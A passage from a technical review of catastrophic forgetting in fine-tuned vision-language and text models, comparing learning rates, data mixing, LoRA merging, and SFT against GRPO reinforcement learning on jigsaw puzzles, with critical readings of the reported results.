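The rows of each $Q$ are the main directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. $\sigma_i$ is 1 where the two sets share a direction, and the angle is zero if nothing has changed. At the same training loss, higher learning rates gave larger angles, and most of this difference appeared early in training.

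Their explanation is that larger steps turn the directions more for the same reduction in loss. In the first 100 steps, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grew by less. Suppose a small step turns the directions by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step twice as large turns them by 2 units and lowers the loss by only 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small steps, which turn the directions by 3 units in total, or two large steps, which turn them by 4.

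Rofin and colleagues also trace some of the forgetting to how the base model was trained. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a region where the loss surface is more sharply curved, and fine-tuning then causes more forgetting. A fine-tuning learning rate that is safe for one base model may therefore harm another.

### Choosing settings by both scores

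People who fine-tune a model usually pick the settings with the best score on the target task. In Li and colleagues' results, they would choose the backbone run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Compared with the run at 10⁻⁶, it scores 0.19 points higher on ImageNet but loses 32 more points on MMMU and VMCBench.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found the same problem in text models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and compared two settings, each averaged over three runs. The setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on the new task, but 9.27 points more on a set of general tests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. They propose choosing the settings $\lambda$ with the largest gain among those that keep the loss within a limit:

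$$\max_{\lambda}\ \Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ are the changes in score on the new task and on the general tests, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. With a limit of 2 points, the best choice under this rule would be Li and colleagues' backbone run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

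These results also weaken the argument that SFT causes forgetting because it trains on answers the model did not write. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a case where other researchers had reported heavy forgetting with SFT and little with RL. With different training settings, SFT matched the RL method GRPO on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tests. They also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model learns from its own attempts with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct answer. It worked over a wider range of settings than SFT, so on-policy training may still be easier to use.

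*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also compares two learning rates, though they differ only by a factor of four. Supervised fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered a model's instruction-following score from 73.9 to 54.4. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the score fell only to 68.9, and results on two mathematics competitions were within a point of those at the higher rate.

A lower learning rate doesn't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes short runs that trained a text model, Qwen3-14B-Base, to write out its reasoning. After one epoch, its instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The slower run had learned less by then. A second epoch raised one of its target scores to 88.9%, close to the faster run's 90.5%, but its instruction-following score was still only 41.6%. The base model had not been instruction-tuned,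 so this case differs from most VLM fine-tuning. Still, it is a reason to measure held-out scores at several rates rather than assume the lowest is safest.

### Familiar images with new questions

Lowering the learning rate didn't prevent Qwen2.5-VL-3B from losing accuracy on ImageWikiQA. After ImageNet training at 10⁻⁶, its accuracy fell 10.4 points, from 53.35% to 42.95%. This matters in practice because someone who trains a model to classify X-rays is likely to ask it other questions about X-rays.

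Li and colleagues' main results table almost certainly has a mislabelled column. The column for familiar images with new questions lists a gain of 1.06 points for the same run, which seems to contradict the finding above. But this gain matches the model's rise from 86.80% to 87.87% on flowers, cars and Caltech101, which are new images with the familiar question. The paper nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that a low learning rate prevents forgetting on new questions.

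The other values in the column probably also belong to flowers, cars and Caltech101. They include a loss of 16.56 points from training the backbone at 10⁻⁵, a gain of 0.46 with LoRA, and a loss of 9.90 from training the vision encoder at 10⁻⁵. The encoder's loss makes sense under the corrected label. Changing how the model processes images hurt its recognition of other objects much more than its score on MMMU and VMCBench, which fell by 2.76 points. Li and colleagues say ImageWikiQA scores also drop with LoRA, but they give exact figures only for the backbone run at 10⁻⁶.

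To find out why the score fell, they replaced one wrong option in every ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object in the picture. If a question asked what the animal in a picture eats, the options might now be three foods and "beaver", which correctly describes the picture but doesn't answer the question.

| | Usual options (%) | Object's name among the wrong options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25 | 42.05 |
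| After fine-tuning | 42.95 | 5.55 |

(The starting score appears as both 53.35% and 53.25% in the paper.)

The base model also sometimes chose the name, and lost 11.2 points. The fine-tuned model lost 37.4 points and ended far below the 25% that guessing would score on four options, because it kept choosing the name. It still answered with a letter, as instructed, but it had learned to classify the picture whatever the question was. This is also a response bias, but a more lenient scorer or a check of the answer format would miss it.

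Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to ignore the question rather than lost knowledge. The test is good evidence that the model had learned to do this, but it doesn't show that this habit caused the whole 10.4-point loss on the ordinary version, where the object's name isn't an option. There, the model may have chosen whichever option it associated most strongly with the name, or it may have forgotten some facts. Asking the same questions with the object named in the text instead of pictured would help distinguish these explanations.

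It is also unclear whether the problem depends on the images being familiar. ImageWikiQA is the only test in its cell, and its questions are of a different kind from those in MMMU and VMCBench. Testing similar questions about animals and objects outside ImageNet would show whether the habit appears only with familiar photographs or with any photograph of an object.

The test comes from earlier work by three of the same researchers. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) investigated why VLMs name objects less accurately than their own vision encoders do. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors in LLaVA-1.5's last layer, and it identified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The model's own answers reached 47.6% at best. So most of the information had reached the last layer, and the model lacked practice in putting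 it into words. This explains the gaps between VLMs and encoders that Zhai and colleagues reported in 2023 better than forgetting does.

### Mixing in other data

If the model learns to ignore the question because every training question is the same, varied questions should help. Li and colleagues tested this at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ by replacing half of the ImageNet examples with one of three other datasets. Flowers102, which pairs new pictures with the same question, raised the ImageWikiQA score only slightly. OCR-VQA, which has questions about the text on book covers, raised it more, and LLaVA-665K, a broad set of image instructions and answers, raised it the most. None of these sets needed to contain ImageNet pictures, so the variety of the questions probably mattered more than the images.

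They also varied the share of LLaVA-665K in the training data, using 3%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. Performance on ImageWikiQA improved markedly as the share rose to 50%, but did not improve further at 70%. At 50%, ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point of the run with no added data, even though the model trained on only half as many ImageNet examples.

Li and colleagues describe the fix as adding "a small amount" of general data, but half of 1.28 million examples is 640,000, almost all of LLaVA-665K. Someone with 5,000 training images would need only 5,000 general examples for an equal mix, though it is an open question whether so few would work as well.

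Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024. Training a VLM on ImageNet alone lowered its ImageWikiQA score from 38.0% to 30.6%, but training it on ImageNet together with instruction data raised the score to 49.8%. Answering a question about an object starts with recognising it, and with mixed data the model could use its better recognition to answer questions instead of only naming the object.

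Mixing is close to replay, in which a model keeps training on some of its earlier data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay text models need. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text and fitted a formula to the loss on the pretraining data:

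$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning set, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $B$ is 544, so adding 1% of pretraining data divides the middle term by $(1 + 5.44)^{0.74}$, or about 4. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent most forgetting, with almost no effect on the new task.

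That is far less than the 50% that worked best on ImageWikiQA, but the two figures come from different tests. Bethune and colleagues tested how well a model still predicts ordinary text, while Li and colleagues needed to stop a behavior that ImageNet training reinforced at every step. A model could keep its ability to predict text and still answer the wrong question about a photograph.

Replay can even improve performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ran their main experiments on a text model with 150 million parameters and only 4 million tokens of target data. With the best share of general text in the mix, the model learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning would have from up to 1.87 times as much target data. For 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in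 Basque by 2%. They found that replay helps most when the target data is rare in pretraining, as specialist images often are. They kept the amount of target data fixed, so adding an equal amount of general data would double the number of training steps.

The choice of replay data and loss also matters. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta hasn't released the model's pretraining data, so they substituted text from another model's training set. Training on this text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn the new text as well. The forgetting almost disappeared when they instead used KL divergence to penalise changes in the model's predictions on the same text.

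Text that the model generated itself worked equally well with the KL penalty. To produce it, Marek and colleagues gave the model only the start-of-text marker and let it write from there. For a VLM, this would supply text but no images. They also found that, in smaller models, replay made high learning rates safe, which avoids the extra training steps that a low rate needs.

Li and colleagues used the ordinary loss on a substitute dataset, LLaVA-665K, and it helped. One likely reason is that LLaVA-665K consists of questions and answers about images, much like the questions in their tests, whereas Marek and colleagues used general pretraining text for a model that answers questions. However, *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that mixing in an equal share of general visual questions did not prevent the drop in performance in robot training.

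### How much a small dataset changes

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on subsets of their ImageNet set, the smallest containing 0.25% of it. The numbers of passes over the data given below are calculated from their step counts and a batch size of 16. The base model scored 80.11%.

| Share of the data | Images (approx.) | Passes | ImageNet accuracy at 10⁻⁶ (%) | ImageNet accuracy at 10⁻⁵ (%) |
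|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 1 | 91.42 | 91.60 |
| 25% | 320,000 | 4 | 90.18 | 89.08 |
| 2.5% | 32,000 | 1 | 86.99 | 87.46 |
| 0.25% | 3,200 | 10 | 82.03 | 81.82 |

Li and colleagues cite these results when they say that their findings hold for small datasets. But the paper and its appendices give only target-task scores for these runs, not held-out scores, so the results don't show whether the model forgot anything. The model also gained only about 2 points on the target task with 3,200 images, so there may have been little forgetting to measure.

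In an appendix, Li and colleagues report training the same 3-billion-parameter model for 80,000 steps on PathVQA, a set of roughly 20,000 open-ended questions about pathology images. If they used their usual batch size, the model went through the data about 60 times. Its score on MMMU's validation questions fell from 48.4% to 45.0%, and its VMCBench score fell from 75.2% to 74.2%. Its score on a smaller set of MMMU questions rose from 48.0% to 48.7%. These changes are small after so much repetition. A shared answer format can't explain why, because the training answers weren't option letters. However, the appendix gives neither the learning rate nor the PathVQA score, so it is unclear how much the model learned.

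Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts less forgetting with less data. For scientific papers, $\beta$ is 0.30, so cutting the data to a tenth halves the middle term. They measured each model when its loss on unseen target text was lowest. With little data, that point comes early, before overfitting sets in. Training on a small set past that point should cause more forgetting than the formula predicts.

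### Five fields in sequence

Li and colleagues also tested their approach on MLLM-CL, a benchmark that trains a model on satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order. They trained the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B directly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and, separately, trained a new LoRA addition for each field, merging it into the weights before starting the next. The table compares both methods with the benchmark's own results for ordinary LoRA. No method replayed earlier examples, and scores are percentages.

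| Method | Satellite: just trained | Satellite: end | Medicine: end | Driving: end | Science: end | Finance: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 80.72 | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 |
| LoRA, merged after each field | 77.59 | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 |
| Direct training at 10⁻⁶ | 77.06 | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 |

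With direct training, the satellite score even rose by 2 points while the model learned the other four fields. Both simple methods also finished with much higher scores than the specialised methods on the first four fields. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the benchmark's paper and changed part of the scoring code for science. Those differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 30 to 50 points between merged and ordinary LoRA. A more plausible reason is that ordinary LoRA uses one small addition for all fields, so training on later fields overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones, while merging gives each field its own addition.

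The same approach worked less well on a harder sequence. In *Replay-free Sequential Fine-tuning of Medical VLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on pathology, surgery, cell types and radiology in turn. With merged LoRA, pathology accuracy fell from 68.9% to 53.6% by the end. With direct training at a low learning rate, it reached only 61.2% at first and ended at 54.5%. This drop was smaller mainly because the model had learned less pathology initially, although its surgery score stayed within half a point.

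Ordinary LoRA also did badly in another medical test. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on questions about eye images and then on PathVQA. With ordinary LoRA, its accuracy on the eye questions dropped by more than 50%, compared with 5% for the paper's proposed method.

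## Jigsaw puzzles: bare answers, worked answers and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues varied the learning rate and the mix of questions, but always trained on ready-made answers. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of teaching Qwen2.5-VL to solve jigsaw puzzles. They differ in the answers used for training, and one lets the model learn from its own attempts.

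Each puzzle was a photograph cut into a 3-by-3 grid, with the nine pieces shuffled. The model had to list the piece numbers in the order that restores the picture. There are 362,880 possible orders, and a random order puts an average of one piece in the right place. Before training, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models solved none of the 100 test puzzles. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL also solved none, and they placed individual pieces correctly about as often as random guessing would. To improve from zero on this task, a model has to learn a real skill, whereas much of the apparent learning in CoIN was only learning a new answer format.

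### Four ways to teach the same puzzle

All four kinds of training used puzzles from the same set of about 22,000 photographs:

- SFT on bare answers, which contain only the correct order.
- SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, followed by the correct order.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model writes its own reasoning and answers.
- SFT on the model's own worked answers. After GRPO had finished, the trained model answered the training puzzles again. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answers, about 65% of them, and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model.

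GPT-4o can't solve these puzzles, so it was given the correct order and asked to write up to 150 words of planning notes on colours and edges. It had to use cautious language and could not state the order. In the printed example, GPT-4o writes that a yellow edge in one piece "could possibly align" with another. Notes like this describe the pieces but don't work out where they go.

### How GRPO works

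For each puzzle, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. The model writes four different answers, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program scores each answer. The hit reward is the share of the nine positions that are correct. The accuracy reward is 1 if the whole order is correct and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are each inside the required tags and the answer is a list of digits without repeats.
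3. The program compares each answer's total reward $r_i$ with those of the other three:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

4. The update makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the four answers place 0, 1, 1 and 4 pieces correctly, all in the right format. They all get the format reward and none gets the accuracy reward, so only their hit rewards differ. The mean is 1.5 pieces and the standard deviation is also 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero. A model that never solves a whole puzzle would therefore learn almost nothing from the accuracy reward alone, which is why the hit reward matters so much at the start.

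SFT and GRPO both work by changing the log-probability of tokens. SFT gives every token of the supplied answer a weight of 1. GRPO uses tokens that the model wrote and gives each the weight

$$A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's current probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy of the model. The second term comes from a KL penalty and pulls the model back towards the reference. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so a token whose probability has halved gets only 0.04 of extra weight. They also replaced the reference every two epochs, because the divergence exploded in longer runs. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer pulled the model towards the base model but towards a version that had already learned from the puzzles.

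### Puzzle scores and held-out scores

RefCOCO, in the last column, asks for the coordinates of a box around a described object. All scores are in per cent.

| Model and training | Steps | Puzzles | MMMU | MMStar | POPE | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3B**, base model | | 0 | 46.9 | 56.2 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
| SFT, bare answers | 200 | 53 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 85.9 | 6.1 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 70 | 43.0 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
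| GRPO | 27,360 | 66 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| SFT, own worked answers | 2,670 | 70 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| **7B**, base model | | 0 | 51.3 | 62.8 | 86.2 | 90.0 |
| SFT, bare answers | 400 | 80 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 32.9 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 46.1 | 59.1 | 74.1 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| SFT, own worked answers | 3,000 | 81 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 83.1 | 81.4 |

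With only 100 test puzzles, the differences between the 7B model's four puzzle scores could easily be due to chance. The differences on held-out benchmarks are far too large to be chance. GRPO lowered the 7B model's MMMU score by 1.3 points, while SFT on bare answers lowered it by 28.9.

At 16 examples per step, the bare-answer runs used about 3,200 examples for the 3B model and 6,400 for the 7B model. Neither run completed a single pass over the data, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the damage, and a few thousand very uniform answers were enough to cause it. The larger model lost more on most tests, but it also trained for twice as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are more fragile.

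GRPO's main disadvantage is its cost. Each step used four puzzles with four answers each, so the whole run generated about 438,000 answers. It took 710 GPU-hours for the 3B model and 2,200 for the 7B model, compared with 2.3 and 4 for bare answers. (The paper describes the GRPO run as ten epochs, but at its own figure of 5,472 steps per epoch, 27,360 steps make five.)

### What a score of 0.0 means

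Guessing would score about 25% on MMStar and about 50% on POPE. The 7B model trained on bare answers scored 0.0% and 16.3%, so most of its answers must have been in a form the scorer didn't accept.

On RefCOCO, the base model answers with a small structured record containing the box's coordinates and a label. Zhang and colleagues show that after training on bare answers, the model often wrote a plain list of numbers instead, as it had for the puzzles. They don't print any of its MMStar answers, but answers in the same format would explain its score of exactly zero.

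In Zhu and colleagues' bird training, a shared answer format protected the held-out scores. RefCOCO and the jigsaw puzzles also both use answers with numbers in square brackets, but the numbers mean different things, and this partial match seems to have been harmful. The 3B model lost 82.8 points on RefCOCO but only 1.0 on POPE.

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a similar failure in text models. They fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. When one of them received the message "Hello, world!", it replied with an amount of carbohydrate. On average, the base models identified 98.8% of off-topic requests as unrelated to food, while the fine-tuned models identified only 22.6%.

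So the zero is almost no evidence about whether Qwen could still understand the MMStar pictures. The model hadn't started answering everything with number lists, since it still answered 67.1% of DocVQA's questions about scanned documents, down from 94.4%, and many of those answers are words. Its MMMU score of 22.4% is harder to interpret, because guessing, unreadable answers and a real loss of ability could all contribute. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores based on the option the model gave the highest probability, which would help to separate these causes.

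### Why the model's own answers do less harm

Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step. Let $u$ be a token in a puzzle answer and $v$ a token in an answer the model already knew, each with the text before it. One step of training on $u$ changes the log-probability of $v$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\,\mathcal{A}(v)\,\mathcal{K}(v,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u)$$

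Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the change in vocabulary scores that would make $u$ more likely. $\mathcal{A}(v)$ describes how the log-probability of $v$ responds to changes in its own scores. The middle factor, $\mathcal{K}(v,u)$, is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change made for $u$ also moves the scores at $v$. If $u$ and $v$ relied on entirely separate weights, $\mathcal{K}(v,u)$ would be zero and training on the puzzle couldn't affect the old answer.

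Small effects add up if they are all in the same direction. If each step lowered the log-probability of $v$ by 0.01, the probability of $v$ would fall to about 37% of its starting value after 100 steps.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much training on a puzzle answer changed the probability of the base model's own RefCOCO answers. From this they estimated a lower bound on the size of the kernel, and the bound was much larger for bare answers than for either kind of worked answer. Reasoning also made the final order easier to predict for nearly all of the 100 puzzles they checked. Without it, the model has to output the digits immediately, with no basis for predicting them.

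Magnitude doesn't explain why GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting than the model's own. In the 3B model, the kernel was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore turned to the direction of the change. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the effect of $u$ on $v$ is a dot product of two gradients, which is the same in either order:

$$\Delta\log\pi(v)\big|_{u} \approx \eta\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(u) \approx \Delta\log\pi(u)\big|_{v}$$

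If learning the old answers made a certain style of puzzle reasoning more probable, then training on that reasoning should now support the old answers. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text, and found that the base model's perplexity was lower on its own style of reasoning than on GPT-4o's. They also tracked the perplexity of the base model's old RefCOCO answers during training. It rose steadily when they trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, but when they trained on the model's own reasoning, it fell in the 3B model and stayed low in the 7B model.

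The measurements fit the theory, but the argument has a gap. A sentence can be probable because it uses common words rather than because the model learned to locate objects. The symmetry holds only for one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas the usual optimisers rescale the gradient for each weight. To apply the symmetry to pretraining, Zhang and colleagues must assume that the kernel has stayed roughly stable since then.

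A further experiment supports the practical claim better than the theory does. GRPO was stopped after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. The correct order was added to each response the model had written by then, and the base model was fine-tuned on these responses for 4,100 steps. The 3B model reached 84% on the puzzles and the 7B model 79%. Their RefCOCO scores were 84.5% and 86.0%, compared with 74.2% and 52.5% after the same number of steps on GPT-4o's reasoning.

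Most of that early reasoning must have led to the wrong order, so its quality can't be what protected the old skills. The correct orders came from outside the model, as they did with GPT-4o's notes, but the text between the puzzle and the answer was different. Using the early reasoning also takes much less compute, because it needs only a fifth of the GRPO run.

Varying the style of the answers didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model on equal parts bare and worked answers, its RefCOCO score fell to 26.5%. They describe the mixture's results as between those of bare answers and GPT-4o's reasoning, but 26.5% is lower than both. Li and colleagues had more success with mixing, probably because they added different questions instead of using only puzzles.

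### Was it the data or the learning rate?

The comparison between GRPO and SFT is confounded because the SFT runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while GRPO used 10⁻⁶ and a KL penalty. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet runs, that tenfold reduction in learning rate alone removed most of the same 3B model's performance loss.

SFT on the model's own answers partly removes the confound, because it used the same higher learning rate as the other SFT runs and, like them, no KL penalty. The 7B model lost 8.6 points on RefCOCO when trained on its own answers, 37.5 with GPT-4o's reasoning and 57.2 with bare answers. The learning rate can't explain the differences between these SFT runs, but it could explain why GRPO lost only 0.6 points.

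Doubling the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ shows that both factors matter. After 300 steps, training on GPT-4o's reasoning had lowered the 3B model's RefCOCO score from 88.8% to 0.2%, while training on the model's own answers had lowered it only to 80.5%. But training the models on their own answers still lowered the 3B model's MMStar score by 13.6 points and the 7B model's RefCOCO score by 19.9.

The experiments don't include SFT on bare puzzle answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so we can't tell how much of the worst damage this gentler setting would have prevented. Joshi and colleagues would expect it to prevent a lot, because text models forgot little in their well-tuned SFT runs. To reduce the work of finding good settings, they suggest testing each candidate on a small sample of the model's earlier abilities.

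Their results show that on-policy data isn't necessary, but leave open whether it has an effect at a given learning rate, which the puzzle experiments test. *Retaining by Doing* also traces the smaller performance loss under RL in text models to on-policy data, rather than to the KL penalty or the way GRPO-like methods compute advantages. Data that is only approximately on-policy can also reduce forgetting, which fits the success of training on reasoning from a model one epoch into GRPO.

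There is wider agreement that the KL penalty isn't what protects old skills. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), VLMs learned several tasks in turn. SFT lowered their general scores, while RL raised a general-knowledge score from 52.1% to 54.2%, and the KL penalty wasn't the main reason for the difference. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* is far less favourable to RL, but it also reports experiments in which GRPO's KL penalty failed to reduce forgetting and only made new tasks harder to learn.

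Zhang and colleagues' ranking mostly held when they trained text-only Qwen models on mathematics and science. After training on science questions, a 3B model lost 14.6 points on GSM8K with bare answers, 9.9 with GPT-4o's reasoning and 2.7 with its own reasoning. But on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, the model trained on bare answers scored 43.2%, higher than the 40.8% for the one trained on its own reasoning. The evidence for VLMs comes from one task and two sizes of one model.

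### Lasting damage to the vision encoder

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, varies the learning rate and length of training for both methods. It trains Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the image sets from the 2023 tests. GRPO caused very little forgetting at any of the settings tested. The results of SFT depended heavily on the settings, and high learning rates improved accuracy on the training domain but caused catastrophic losses on others. The SFT results agree with those of Li and colleagues, and the comparison suggests that GRPO's practical advantage is a wider range of safe settings.

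The same paper includes a test for damage that a change of answer form can't explain. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task, using SFT for one model and GRPO for another, then took out each model's vision encoder and retrained it separately. The SFT model's encoder still did worse than the original encoder, while the GRPO model's did about as well as the original.

An encoder writes no text, so a habit of answering with numbers or letters can't explain its poorer result after retraining. This makes the result better evidence of real loss than a low benchmark score, though longer or different retraining might have restored the information. The finding also fits Li and colleagues' run in which training the encoder at the higher rate hurt the recognition of other objects. Freezing the encoder would avoid this kind of damage, but not the response bias in the backbone.

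### Which attention heads survive

Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for signs of preservation inside a text model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on science questions and then searched for its circuit, the set of attention heads that produces its answers to chemistry questions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel.

They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which molecule the question names. A mask $m_h$ between 0 and 1 replaces part of head $h$'s output on the original prompt with its output on the changed one:

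$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{changed}}$$

The search looks for the smallest set of heads whose replacement makes the model give the answer that fits the changed prompt. It selected 297 heads in the base model (51.6% of the total), about 265 after SFT and 296 after RL. The SFT circuit contained about 52% of the heads selected in the base model, and the RL circuit about 68%.

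Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. Each circuit includes about half of all heads, so a random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of the base circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would contain 51%. The overlap after SFT is barely above chance. Running the search twice on the unchanged base model would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

The circuit's survival also doesn't directly show that the heads behind older skills survived, because the circuit handles chemistry questions, which are close to the new task. According to the method section, the RL run started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. It can't show what RL would have done to the base model.

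### Correct answers in someone else's style

The mathematical model in Liang and colleagues, which separates an answer's meaning from its wording, offers a simpler account of the gap between SFT and RL. On any one prompt, both methods move the model's grasp of the meaning in the same direction, but by different amounts:

$$\text{change under RL} = P(\text{correct}) \times \text{change under SFT}$$

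$P(\text{correct})$ is the total probability that the model gives to all wordings of the correct answer. If it is 0.05, RL changes the meaning of the model's answers only a twentieth as much as SFT does. This is one reason RL learns slowly on tasks the model rarely gets right, such as the jigsaws.

The methods differ more in how they affect wording. RL rewards "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" equally, so a model that starts out equally likely to use each one stays that way. SFT trains the model to favour the wordings preferred by whoever wrote the training answers. When Liang and colleagues made the training answers use every wording equally often, the gap between the methods disappeared in their idealised version of training.

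They also show that the harm can be temporary. If SFT continues for long enough with small steps, the errors on both the old and the new task return to zero. In simulations with eight tasks and only 25 examples each, RL also caused some forgetting because the examples were chosen at random, but it caused less than SFT at every learning rate they tried.

This could help explain why GPT-4o's reasoning did more harm than the model's own, since both accompanied correct orders but were worded differently. The promise of zero forgetting under RL doesn't apply here, because Qwen already strongly prefers some wordings, and RL can strengthen a preference that happens to accompany correct answers.

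### When reinforcement learning lowers other scores

Several VLMs trained with RL score below their base models. For example, Kumar and colleagues reported a 67% relative loss in counting performance after RL training on medical questions.

In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on questions about images affects performance on mathematics problems without images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 47,000 questions from 24 datasets. One version, Vision-R1, received rewards for correct answers. Their own version, Vision-SR1, also received a reward if its description of the image was enough to answer the question without the image.

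| Model | GSM8K: before | Vision-R1 | Vision-SR1 | MATH-500: before | Vision-R1 | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 78.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| 7B | 86.0 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 70.8 |

The paper states that RL on images degraded performance on both tests. Its results show this clearly only for the 7B model on MATH-500, where the losses were 5.2 and 2.6 points. The 3B model improved on both tests. The larger loss amounts to 26 of the 500 questions in MATH-500, which is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence from a single run. Training also began with SFT on 9,000 examples, so RL may not have caused the whole drop.

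In *Vision-G1*, Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found larger losses outside mathematics. They compared five models, their own and other groups', all trained with RL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tests in the table include descriptive questions about scientific charts (CharXiv), questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD) and questions that involve several images (MuirBench).

| Model | MathVista | MMMU | CharXiv | VQA-RAD | MuirBench |
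|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.4 | 58.6 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| MM-Eureka | 73.0 | 52.7 | 67.8 | 40.2 | 23.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 73.5 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 64.9 | 41.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 75.1 | 53.6 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 59.0 |
| VL-Rethinker | 74.9 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| Vision-G1 | 76.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 | 72.1 | 61.5 |

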